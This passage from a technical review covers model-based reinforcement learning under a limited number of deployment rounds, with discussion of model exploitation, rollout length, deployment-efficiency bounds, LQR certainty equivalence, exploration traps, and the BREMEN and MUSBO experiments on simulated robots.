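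Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept optimising the policy without refitting the model, and measured the model's error on each intermediate policy. The error grew with distance from the original policy, but it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. This is one reason to expect gains to accumulate, since a later round with more data might allow a larger policy change at the same error. However, the experiment varied the amount of data from a single policy, so it doesn't show that data from successive policies has this effect.

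### When the model prefers the worse policy

Model errors compound under any policy, including one chosen at random. Optimisation adds model exploitation, because it selects policies whose returns the model overestimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real system. The paper proves that, if the policy can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. With an exploitable model, a small change to some policy raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. Restricting the search to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the problem.

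The theorem covers finite state and action spaces, and a wrong ranking counts however small the error. A second result limits the size of the error. If the total variation error is at most 0.01 for every state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model and the real system can't disagree about two policies by more than 0.83 each way at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is about 50, half the maximum return. These limits can't be tightened, so part of the trouble with long horizons doesn't come from a loose proof.

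A policy does not always exploit the errors in its model. Janner and colleagues found that predicted and real returns were highly correlated on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, when they trained the policy on short imagined rollouts. Across their tasks, the model tended to *underestimate* the real return.

### Short rollouts from real states

Their method, MBPO, starts each imagined rollout from a state in the real data and runs it for only $k$ steps. Write $\epsilon_{m'}$ for the model error under the new policy. After some algebra, the penalty for such a branched rollout is

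$$\frac{2r_{max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right]$$

The first term arises because the rollout starts from states the old policy visited, and the second is the model error over $k$ steps. An extra step adds $\epsilon_{m'}$ and removes $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$, so it helps only while $\epsilon_{m'}$ is smaller. With $\epsilon_\pi = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.005$, the best length is 7 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The penalty in the second case is still 169 against a maximum return of 100, so the formula is better for judging the direction of a change than for certifying a policy. If only the error on old data is available, an extra step adds $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, which always exceeds the saving, so the best $k$ is zero and the model is not used.

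In the Hopper experiments, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but fixing them at 1 step kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them worked less well than on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

MBPO updates its policy after every real step, so the current policy stays close to recent data. A loop with five deployments has to change the policy much more on each batch. Short rollouts from old states then cover fewer of the states the new policy will reach, and the learner has to estimate later consequences separately, usually with a learned value function.

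Short rollouts can also miss the reward. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains VLA policies, large pretrained networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. The reward only records whether the robot succeeded. Longer imagined rollouts gave better policies over the range tested, possibly because more of the rollouts that began early in a task reached success. The world model, a transition model for camera images, was specially trained to limit compounding error. In a visual comparison over 100 steps, an earlier type of model began to drift substantially after 50 steps in several cases.

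Other recent work lets the rollout length depend on the model's uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the fixed limit and stops a rollout when uncertainty exceeds a threshold taken from the training data, so rollouts can be long in familiar regions and short elsewhere. *ELVIS* (2026) trains several value estimators, uses them to estimate uncertainty, and gives less weight to the later part of a rollout when that uncertainty is high. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to training the model itself. The model predicts from its own earlier predictions until its uncertainty gets too high, and only the steps before that point count towards the training loss.

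These cut-offs keep $k$ small where $\epsilon_{m'}$ is likely to be large, but they depend on the uncertainty estimate, which can be low even when the prediction is wrong.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data with different random choices. Janner and colleagues train seven networks and pick one at random for each imagined step. Averaging over models can lower $\epsilon_m$ a little, but the main benefit is that a policy can't rely on a mistake that only one network makes. Using seven networks takes seven times as much model training, and they may still share a mistake. In Ross and Bagnell's delayed helicopter task, for example, no model in the class could represent the delay, so the models in an ensemble would have made similar wrong predictions.

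Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a single network and alternate between updating the model and the policy within a round, so the policy trains against a series of slightly different models. They say this makes the policy overfit the model much less.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. MOReL, an offline method, goes further and replaces very uncertain transitions with a state the policy can't leave. Such penalties keep the policy near states where the measured $\epsilon_m$ still applies, which limits the damage from a large $\epsilon_\pi$, but they don't make the model more accurate.

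Over repeated rounds, such penalties have the drawback of caution that Laroche and Tachet des Combes warn about, since the policy avoids the states whose data would most improve the next model. R-Max, an older exploration method, instead steers the learner towards uncertain states.

### Small policy steps and guaranteed improvement

Limiting the policy change reduces $\epsilon_\pi$ directly but also limits the possible gain. By the first step of the comparison above, a policy with $\epsilon_\pi = 0.01$ can't beat the old one by more than 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.9$, even with a perfect model. Several papers nevertheless prove that the policy never gets worse over a loop of limited steps.

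Luo and colleagues search jointly for a model and a nearby policy that maximise the predicted return minus a penalty for model error. The penalty must be large enough to make this score a lower bound on the real return, and it must be zero if the model is exact. The old policy paired with the true model is always a candidate, and its score equals the old policy's real return. The chosen pair scores at least as much, and the new policy's real return is at least that score. So the real return never falls from round to round, and it converges to a local maximum. The theorem sets no minimum gain, so the return may stay level for a while.

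The argument requires the true dynamics to be in the model class and the search to find the best pair of model and policy in every round. With neural networks, nobody can check either condition. One version of the penalty also contains the largest error over all states, which nobody can measure from a finite batch. The tested algorithm, SLBO, drops the limit on policy change and the joint search, which tended to make training unstable, so its good results in simulation are not evidence for the theorem.

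Ji, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *When to Update Your Model*, object that most such analyses hold the model fixed, whereas refitting it can change the policy abruptly. They compare two successive models, each with a nearly optimal policy for that model, and state that

$$J(\pi_2) - J(\pi_1) \ge \kappa(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2) + \hat J_2^* - \hat J_1^* - \epsilon_{opt}$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the errors of the two models on their own policies' states, $\hat J_1^*$ and $\hat J_2^*$ are the best returns possible in each model, and $\epsilon_{opt}$ is the optimiser's shortfall. The factor $\kappa$ is $2\gamma r_{max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. A refined version assumes that predicted values change smoothly with the state and that refitting changes the model by at most a fixed amount for *every* state and action.

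The inequality can't be right in general. Suppose the machine always moves from its start to state A, the old model predicts state B, and both states give a reward of 1 forever. Correcting the mistake lowers the model error, so the formula implies a real gain, but both policies already get the maximum reward. In a standard comparison of real and predicted returns, both errors have a minus sign, so a more accurate model reduces the possible loss but doesn't guarantee a gain.

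Their practical rule, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to collect data until a rough estimate of how much refitting will change the model reaches a threshold, and then refit. The estimate is the growth in the range of visited states times the model's error on the new data. On two simulated robots, the rule gave higher returns than refitting at fixed intervals, with fewer refits. The amount of new data needed to reach the threshold tended to grow during training, which suggests that later batches should be larger. The threshold needs tuning for each task. *How to Fine-tune the Model* (2023) replaces it with an objective that adjusts each model update by weighing the size of the change against the model's error.

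*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a guarantee that can certify a gain from old data if the prediction errors on that data are small enough. The new policy must not make any action more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as before. This also limits how much more often it can visit poorly covered states, and so controls the coverage ratio. The model must respond smoothly to changes in its input, which the paper encourages by using networks with a built-in limit on how sharply the output can change. The bound on the gap between real and predicted return multiplies the prediction errors by a factor that depends on how much the policy changes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is 10 if the policy doesn't change, 19 if some action becomes 1.05 times as likely, and 110 at 1.1 times. It grows without limit as the ratio approaches $1/\gamma$, about 1.11.

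The algorithm they tested discourages larger changes without forbidding them. It did better than PPO, a standard method without a transition model, on 57 Atari games, but it updates the policy on real data and uses the model mainly to learn a better representation of the game. A variant that trained its policy on imagined rollouts made progress in several games, but its median score was below that of the methods they compared it with.

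The algorithm also updates after every 1,024 transitions, so very small steps are practical for it, but not for a plant operator. Suppose the best action in some state is one that the old controller takes 1% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, raising that to 50% within the limit takes at least 38 rounds, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 390. An operator limited to ten deployments has to take much larger steps, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

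## How many rounds are needed, and why gains shrink or stop

That example takes 38 rounds because each policy may move only a limited distance from the one before. Some problems take many rounds even without such a limit, because a learner can't collect useful data on the later stages of a task until it has learned to reach them.

### Why a larger batch cannot replace a round

In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked how many deployments a learner needs to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Each deployment may collect a large batch of $N$ trajectories, but $N$ can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without that limit, one deployment would be enough, because the learner could take random actions until the batch was large enough to evaluate every policy.

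They answer the question for linear Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, not the constant in Ross and Bagnell's bounds.

The hard case in their proof works like a maze. If the maze has 60 layers with ten doors in each, one door in each layer leads to the next layer and the other nine lead to dead ends. One dead end somewhere in the maze gives slightly more reward than the rest, and the learner has to find it. A batch of a million runs can try every combination of doors in the first six layers once. The learner then knows the way through those layers and can start the next batch from there, so mapping the maze takes ten rounds. A batch ten times as large gets only one layer further per round. Mapping the maze in five rounds would take a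 trillion runs per batch, and mapping it in one would take $10^{60}$. Telling the better dead end from the others takes additional runs because it requires repeated visits.

The general lower bound has the same form. Up to a constant factor, the learner needs at least

$$K \ge \frac{H}{\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil}$$

deployments, and the batch size appears only inside the logarithm.

The number is higher if every deployed policy must be deterministic. Such a policy takes the same path through the maze on every run, so a batch of any size covers only one dead end. Even a learner that knows which doors lead on has $(d-1)(H-1)$ dead ends to check. In the worst case, it returns the wrong policy with probability at least 1/10 unless it deploys more than $(d-1)(H-1)/2$ policies, which is more than 265 for $d = 10$ and $H = 60$.

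Huang and colleagues also give algorithms that nearly match both bounds, using on the order of $dH$ deployments for deterministic policies and $H$ for unrestricted ones. The second algorithm explores one layer per round. It uses the data on earlier layers to compute a set of policies that together cover the next layer, then deploys a random mixture of them. This set resembles a policy cover, which *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) describes as a small set of policies such that, for any state, one of them reaches it with nearly the highest possible probability. The algorithm explores without using the reward, so the finished dataset can be used for any linear reward function. Huang and colleagues count the whole mixture as one deployment, whereas Matsushima and colleagues would count each policy in it.

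Using so few rounds requires a great deal of data. The guarantee for unrestricted policies contains the term $d^7H^2/\nu^{14}$, where $\nu$ measures how well any policy can reach the least accessible combination of features. At $\nu = 0.1$, dividing by $\nu^{14}$ multiplies this term by $10^{14}$. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) keeps the $H$ deployments and reduces the total to the order of $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, with no factor of $\nu$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. More recently, Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses at most $H$ exploration policies (*Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*).

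Above the minimum number of rounds, an operator can use more rounds with smaller batches. With deterministic policies, going from about $2dH$ to $6dH$ rounds lowers the batch size in the guarantee from the order of $H^9d^6/\varepsilon^4$ to $H^5d^{3.6}/\varepsilon^{2.4}$. Halving the permitted error then multiplies the batch size by about five instead of 16. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is exact.

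Few real systems are as harsh as the maze, but layers also occur outside the proof. In the Atari game Breakout, a player who can't yet keep the ball in play never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. In a staged medical treatment, a patient may drop out if the first stage doesn't work, which leaves too little data on the second. The bound is lower if the starting states already cover most of the system or if every state is only a few steps away. It applies to a learner that starts with no data. If an old plant controller already runs full production cycles, its log may cover many of the layers in advance. The five to ten deployments that Matsushima and colleagues aimed for can therefore still be realistic for such a plant, though they can't be enough for every problem.

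### Counting rounds by what they cost

A deployed policy also has to perform well while the learner improves it. Theorists measure this with regret, defined here as the total return lost over $T$ episodes compared with running the best policy from the start. The best online learners, which can update after every episode, keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews how few batches are enough to achieve the same order of regret.

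For problems with a finite number of states and actions, on the order of $H + \log\log T$ batches are enough, which is close to the proven minimum. The $\log\log T$ term barely grows. In base two, it increases by one when the number of episodes goes from a million to a trillion. In bandit problems, where decisions don't lead to later states, $\log\log T$ batches are enough, so the dependence on $H$ comes from the layers. For linear problems, the best known method still needs on the order of $\log T$ batches to keep regret that low. Yin and colleagues call it a major open problem whether $\log\log T$ is possible beyond linear problems, so none of these results can be used to predict how many rounds a neural-network transition model will need.

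The size of the batches matters too. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) summarizes earlier results in which a learner that rarely switches policy, and chooses when to do so, typically gets $\sqrt{K}$ regret over $K$ episodes with on the order of $\log K$ updates. With batches of fixed size, it needs about $\sqrt{K}$ updates. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is roughly 20 updates against 1,000. An operator often can't choose when to update, though. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) study learners whose batches are imposed from outside. For bandits with random rewards, they find that the damage depends on how fast the batches grow relative to one another. Growth matters because a learner has to commit to a policy for the whole of the next batch based on the earlier ones. If the next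 batch is a hundred times as large as everything before it, an early mistake does a lot of damage.

Several rounds can be necessary even without sampling noise. In *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023) study a learner that may query a polynomial number of state-action pairs per batch and receives the exact reward and full next-state distribution for each. The long-run value of each action is a linear function of $d$ known features. They construct problems where the number of batches needed grows at least as fast as $\log\log d$. No learner could solve an earlier set of hard problems with one batch, but two batches made them easy, which had suggested that a single update might be all that matters. The $\log\log d$ growth is very slow, but it rules out any general guarantee that two or three rounds are enough.

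A learner also needs more rounds when it can't tell in advance how hard the problem is. For bandit problems where the goal is to find the best of several options, *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) shows that the number of batches must grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples required.

### Why gains shrink even when nothing goes wrong

Linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in control engineering, uses a linear model with no hidden layers, and its gains can be worked out on paper. The next state is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $u_t$ is the control input and $w_t$ is random disturbance. Engineers know the cost, which is quadratic in the state and the input, but not the matrices $A$ and $B$. They estimate the matrices from data and use the controller that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. This is called certainty equivalence.

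Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the estimates of the system's matrices are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the controller's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the matrices changes the controller by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Because the cost is flat around the best controller, a small change in the controller raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that change. With $n$ samples, the estimation error typically falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap to the optimum falls as $1/n$.

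If the gap after the first batch is 16, later rounds go as follows.

| Round | Total data with equal batches | Gap | Total data with doubling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

With equal batches, the second round raises the return by 8, the third by 2.7 and the fourth by 1.3. In general, round $n$ raises it by $16/(n(n-1))$. The gains shrink because each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total data, not because of a fault in the model, the optimiser or the data. An experimenter who can measure the return only to within 0.5 cannot detect the gain of 0.38 in round seven, so the loop appears to have stalled even though a gap of 2.3 remains.

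Doubling the total data each round keeps halving the gap, but every round needs as much new data as all the earlier ones combined. This suits a system where data are easy to collect and updates are difficult. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) refit their model on such a schedule in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, and a thousandfold increase in data takes only ten refits. An operator whose batches each cover one week of production is limited to the results in the equal-batch column.

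The $1/n$ rate also doesn't apply from the first round, because a controller based on poor estimates may fail to stabilise the system. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier robust controller that allows for errors in the model. The robust controller tolerates larger errors, but its guaranteed gap shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so it is the better choice only early on. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that existing methods of this type need either a stabilising controller to begin with or extremely small initial errors.

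The formula for the gap contains the amount of data but not the number of rounds. Four batches collected at once, with equally informative inputs, would give roughly the same gap of 4. A comparison using equal amounts of data could then show no benefit from the loop, even though every round improved the controller. The tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) adds that for almost any set of logged inputs and states, least squares with certainty equivalence is within a constant factor of the best possible use of that data, so the result depends mainly on how informative the data are.

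### The noise this calculation needs

If a controller follows its rule exactly, the data it produces may not be enough to identify the system. Suppose a machine with one state and one input follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ plus disturbance, and the old controller sets $u_t = -0.5x_t$. The state then halves at each step, apart from the disturbance. A machine with $x_{t+1} = 0.75x_t + 0.5u_t$ and the same disturbance would produce the same log. If the state and the input count equally in the cost, the best controller is $-0.62x_t$ for the first machine and $-0.44x_t$ for the second, and the engineers can't determine which to use, however much more data they collect with the old controller.

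Adding random noise to the input separates the two machines, but the noise itself has a cost. Let its variance be $\sigma^2$. Mania and colleagues show that over $T$ steps the regret is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2$$

The first term is the loss from a poor model and the second is the loss from the noise. Their sum is smallest when $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, a variance of 0.01 gives a total of 200, while a variance ten times larger or smaller gives 1,010.

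The best schedule for regret therefore reduces the noise over time, which makes later data less informative. The gap then falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with equal batches it goes 16, 11.3, 9.2, 8. To get the table's 16, 8, 5.3, 4, the operator has to keep the noise at full strength in every batch, accept the lower return during data collection, and turn the noise off only in the final policy. The loop's reported progress can thus depend on whether researchers measure the policy with or without its exploration noise.

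Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ regret for the general problem. Running close to the best controller yields too little information to identify it exactly. This conflict can disappear when engineers know more about the system in advance. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) covers systems that have only a few unknown parameters and whose natural disturbances reveal them under both the initial and the best controller. These systems need no added noise, and for a long period their regret stays much lower than when learning from scratch.

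Simple noise is enough here because a small variation in the input reveals how the system responds to a large one. In the maze, however, small random variations around a known path rarely open six correct doors in a row. Simchowitz and Foster note that in problems with discrete states and actions, this kind of exploration can take time exponential in the horizon.

### Errors that survive every refit

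Shrinking gains eventually bring a loop close to the optimum. A loop can also stop well short of it, even when its model fits all its data. For example, a delivery robot might have two routes, where route A actually earns 6 per run and route B earns 8.

If the model estimates B correctly but overestimates A at 10, the optimiser chooses A. The next batch shows that A earns only 6, the refit corrects the estimate, and the next policy chooses B, one round late.

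If the model has A right but underestimates B at 5, the optimiser also chooses A. The next batch confirms that A earns 6 but contains no data on B. The refitted model and all later ones therefore still predict 5 for B, and the robot loses 2 on every run. Checking the model error on the latest batch or comparing predicted with real return doesn't reveal the problem, because the error is zero and the two returns are equal.

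The optimiser favours policies whose performance the model overestimates, so deployment tests those overestimates and the new data corrects them. Model exploitation is therefore partly self-correcting across rounds, though each correction can require a bad deployment. Underestimates persist because the policy avoids the situations that would reveal them. Ross and Bagnell's loop avoids this problem by taking half of every batch from a separate exploration distribution, provided that distribution includes route B.

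A larger first batch makes the trap less likely but doesn't remove it. Suppose each run of B earns either 4 or 12 with equal probability. If the learner knows A's value and tries B once, it gives up on B half the time. If it tries B three times, it gives up only when all three runs earn 4, which happens one time in eight. If the whole loop were then repeated with different random seeds, most loops would reach 8 and a few would stay at 6, but averaging them would make it look as if every loop ended slightly below the optimum.

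*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives an exact condition for this kind of failure in bandit problems. A *decoy* is a model in the learner's class that has the correct value for an inferior option but wrongly rates that option as the best. The model that gives A a 6 and B a 5 is a decoy. Always choosing the option that looks best succeeds, whatever the initial data, if and only if the class contains no decoy. If the engineers know that the two routes' earnings add up to 14, then once the robot has learned that A earns 6, the refit has to give B an 8, even without any run on B.

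Transition models usually share some structure between routes, such as the robot's wheels and motors, so data from route A can improve the predictions for route B. But a neural network can just as well generalise wrongly from one route to the other, and the class of such models is too large for anyone to list its decoys.

### When the system changes between rounds

The discussion so far has assumed that the system stays the same, but real machines wear out and customers change their habits. Aggregating data can then do harm, because a model fitted to the whole history averages current conditions with ones that no longer exist.

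*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies problems in which a small fraction of the reward and transition entries can change between deployments. Separately for each state and action, the learner adds past deployments one at a time, starting with the most recent, and stops when the estimates no longer agree within their margins of error. If 1% of the entries can change each time and there are at most 200 states, about 100 past deployments are enough.

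Their bound on the long-run average gap is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the fraction that changes to the number of observations per deployment. Running more rounds doesn't reduce the bound, but collecting four times as many observations in each round halves it. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that a gap has to remain. It also assumes that every state and action appears in the data with some minimum probability. A loop that always deploys the policy that looks best doesn't meet that condition, so a robot that has abandoned route B won't find out if the route later improves.

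### Caution against exploration across rounds

Occasionally running route B would free the robot from its trap, but its operator has reason to object, since B is worse according to all the available evidence. The disagreement is about how much return to give up now for data that might not help later.

Pessimistic methods can fall into this trap even when the model's estimate of route B is correct. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.4 for route A, which has plenty of data, and 3 for route B, which has little. If the model correctly estimates B at 8, a pessimistic learner scores B at $8 - 3 = 5$ and A at $6 - 0.4 = 5.6$, so it stays on A. The new batch reduces only the uncertainty about A, so B's score never improves. An optimistic learner adds the uncertainty, so it tries B even when the estimate is 5, because $5 + 3$ is more than $6 + 0.4$.

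Neither optimism nor pessimism is better in general, even with a single batch. Yin and colleagues report that for bandits, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic choices all have the best possible worst-case guarantee. Pessimism does better if the old policy often chose good options, and optimism can do better if the old policy rarely chose them. An operator whose old controller is already close to optimal has little to gain from exploring.

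Laroche and Tachet des Combes set different priorities depending on who bears the losses. For a service that can lose its users and whose owner's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the total return, they rank a positive average return first, the survival of the user pool second, and the performance of the final policy last, as it matters only marginally.

Whether exploration is worthwhile can depend on how many rounds remain. In their model, suppose a safe policy increases the number of users by 5% per batch, while an exploring policy loses 20% in each of the first two batches and then uses what it found to gain 15% per batch. Starting from 1,000 users, the safe policy has 1,276 after five batches and the exploring policy has 973. After ten batches, the safe policy has 1,629 and the exploring policy has 1,958. The exploring policy catches up at about the eighth batch, so the safe policy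 is the better choice in a loop of five rounds.

Deploying several policies at once reduces the return lost to exploration. If one run in ten takes route B and B returns only 2, the average return of the batch falls from 6 to 5.6. If B returns 8, the average rises to 6.2 in that round and to 8 in every later round, when every run can take B. Even if B has only a one-in-ten chance of returning 8, two further rounds of the same size recover the expected loss of 0.34 per run. This reasoning underlies Laroche and Tachet des Combes' portfolio, which includes a safe older policy, and the diverse policies in the Siemens experiments, where their effect was measured on a simulated plant.

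Diversity also has limits. Ten policies that all pass a safety check based on the current model may all avoid route B, because the check relies on the same wrong estimate. They may also differ too little to explore the next layer of the maze. Another option is to collect data with one policy and use a different one in production. *A Tutorial* (2025) mentions work from 2024 on choosing the next batch so that a learner is sure to improve even though it remains pessimistic about its final policy. The exploring policy still has to run on the real system. Huang and colleagues propose adding a safety requirement to their own setting but leave open how to define it.

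## Simulated robots: a few rounds against offline and online learning

None of these proofs covers a neural-network transition model that engineers refit five or ten times. The evidence for that case comes from experiments, mostly in simulators, where a deployment takes little effort and researchers can repeat the whole loop with new random seeds.

### From ten trials to hundreds of rounds

In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) began with random controls, then ran the loop with one trial per round, keeping all the data. Within ten trials and 17.5 seconds of data, their controller could swing up a pendulum on a real cart and balance it. A cart with a double pendulum took 20 to 30 trials, and a simulated unicycle took about 20. The final unicycle controller kept its balance in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

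PILCO's model is a Gaussian process, which gives a range of plausible predictions that widens away from the data, and the policy optimiser takes this uncertainty into account. When Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept only the average prediction, learning failed on a simulated cart and pendulum. The initial random data contained no states near the upright position, so the model made confident but wrong predictions there. Their loop stops once the task is learned, and they report how many trials that took but not how much each trial improved the policy.

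Gaussian processes become impractical for robots with many joints, so later work turned to neural networks. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) introduced ME-TRPO, which needs 100 to 300 deployments. Most of its rounds add only 3,000 real steps. On six simulated robots, it matched standard methods that don't use a transition model, with about a hundredth of their data.

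With a single network instead of an ensemble, each round of policy optimisation on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, raised the predicted return but lowered the real return. ME-TRPO trains the policy on an ensemble and ends the round when fewer than 70% of the networks predict an improvement. Kurutach and colleagues also tried using the policy's real return to decide when to stop, but this worked less well. They found it too cautious, because the policy explored too little and the next model was worse as a result. Protecting the gain of one round can therefore reduce the gains of later ones.

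*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to video games. Its algorithm, SimPLe, learns a world model that predicts the next screen. It runs 15 rounds of 6,400 interactions after an initial random batch, about two hours of play in total. Given the same amount of play, SimPLe beat Rainbow, a strong method that doesn't use a world model, on most of 26 games. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, the two methods won 13 games each.

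More data brought smaller gains. SimPLe did poorly with 20,000 interactions, but it did almost as well with 50,000 as with 100,000. Its scores then improved up to 500,000, by which point PPO had caught up.

Results also varied widely between runs of the same game. In Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road, and random play almost never gets it across. The policy learned to cross in some runs and never did in others, so the average score over five runs was 16.7 with a standard deviation of 15.7. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that in the failed runs the policy stopped varying its actions too early. The data then covered only the near side of the road, and in the resulting model the chicken could vanish when it went further. Under one final policy, the chicken walked to the second lane and waited there to be hit. The delivery robot that never tries route B has the same problem, and 15 rounds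 of refitting did not solve it in Freeway.

### How BREMEN works

Matsushima and colleagues designed BREMEN for a much tighter limit of five to ten deployments. Each round has three parts.

- **An ensemble.** Five networks learn to predict the next state from all the data so far. At every imagined step, the algorithm picks one of them at random, as ME-TRPO does.
- **A reset.** A further network learns to imitate the actions in the latest batch. The new policy starts as this clone, with random noise added, so optimisation begins from behaviour that has already run on the robot.
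- **Small steps.** The optimiser then takes thousands of trust-region steps on imagined rollouts. Each step may change the action probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\delta$.

The clone and the small steps are meant to keep the policy close to the data without an explicit penalty for leaving it. Matsushima and colleagues support this with a limit on $\epsilon_\pi$, the policy change that does so much damage in Janner and colleagues' return-gap bound. After $T$ steps,

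$$\epsilon_\pi \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon_\beta + \tfrac{1}{4}\log 2\pi} + T\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

where $\epsilon_\beta$ measures the error of the clone. The second term is the drift. A single step can move the policy by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ in total variation, and the proof adds up the steps as if each one led directly away from the clone.

At the paper's settings, the drift term is far above 1, the maximum possible total variation. Ant and Walker2d use $T = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 316. HalfCheetah, with $\delta = 0.1$, gives 447, and Hopper, with 6,000 steps, gives 949. At $\delta = 0.05$, the term passes 1 after seven steps. Reducing it to 0.01 over 2,000 steps would require a $\delta$ a billion times smaller. The proof also limits the change in the worst state, while the algorithm limits only the average change over imagined states.

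The inequality therefore doesn't explain why BREMEN works. Better evidence comes from Matsushima and colleagues, who compared BREMEN with versions that had no clone but were explicitly penalized for moving away from the last deployed policy. Those versions still moved further from it than BREMEN did. Evidently, the thousands of steps largely cancel each other out.

### Five to ten deployments from a random start

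The main experiments use four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, all rewarded for moving forward: the four-legged Ant, the running HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Ant and HalfCheetah get five deployments, while Hopper and Walker2d get ten. The first deployment uses a random policy, and each deployment collects 100,000 or 200,000 transitions. All results are averages over five seeds.

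BREMEN learned successful policies on all four within these limits. Matsushima and colleagues plot the return after each deployment but don't tabulate it, so each round's gain is hard to state precisely. In a later conference presentation, they also report steady improvement on a robot-arm task over ten deployments, again without giving numbers.

*MUSBO* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of how quickly scores improve. They reran BREMEN with its original settings and compared it with their own algorithm, which collects data by choosing actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly. On Cheetah-Run, a version of HalfCheetah with a capped reward, MUSBO scored 550 by the second deployment. BREMEN and a second baseline needed four or five of the five deployments to reach that score. BREMEN's score did not level off early, and it was still below the cap of 1,000 per episode when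 the loop ended.

However, later batches contained less novel data. Su and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the states in each batch and those in all earlier batches. For BREMEN, it fell from 0.972 in the second deployment to 0.903, 0.891 and 0.858 in the next three. Deliberate exploration slowed the decline for MUSBO, where the distance fell only from 0.995 to 0.941.

Smaller batches can prevent gains from starting. With ten deployments of 50,000 transitions, half the smallest batch in the original paper, BREMEN failed to learn a meaningful policy on Hopper. MUSBO learned one, and its returns on Hopper and Walker2d were strongest after the sixth deployment. When Su and colleagues halved the batches again, MUSBO pulled ahead on Hopper only in the eighth or ninth deployment. Stopping after five flat rounds would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

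### Offline methods, repeated

An obvious alternative is to rerun a good offline method after every deployment. Matsushima and colleagues tried this with BCQ and BRAC, which use no transition model and keep the policy close to the actions in the data. They also restricted ME-TRPO and SAC to the same deployments and tuned them for that limit. All four methods often made little or no progress.

Tests with a single batch help explain this. The data came from partly trained SAC policies, and the HalfCheetah policy had a return of about 4,100. The table gives the return of each method's new policy after one offline round on HalfCheetah.

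| Method | 1,000,000 transitions | 100,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREMEN | 8,055 | 6,095 | 5,823 |
| BRAC | 7,192 | 2,505 | −597 |
| BCQ | 5,783 | 3,915 | 1,319 |
| ME-TRPO | 1,804 | 2 | −73 |
| Clone only | 4,281 | 4,266 | 4,230 |

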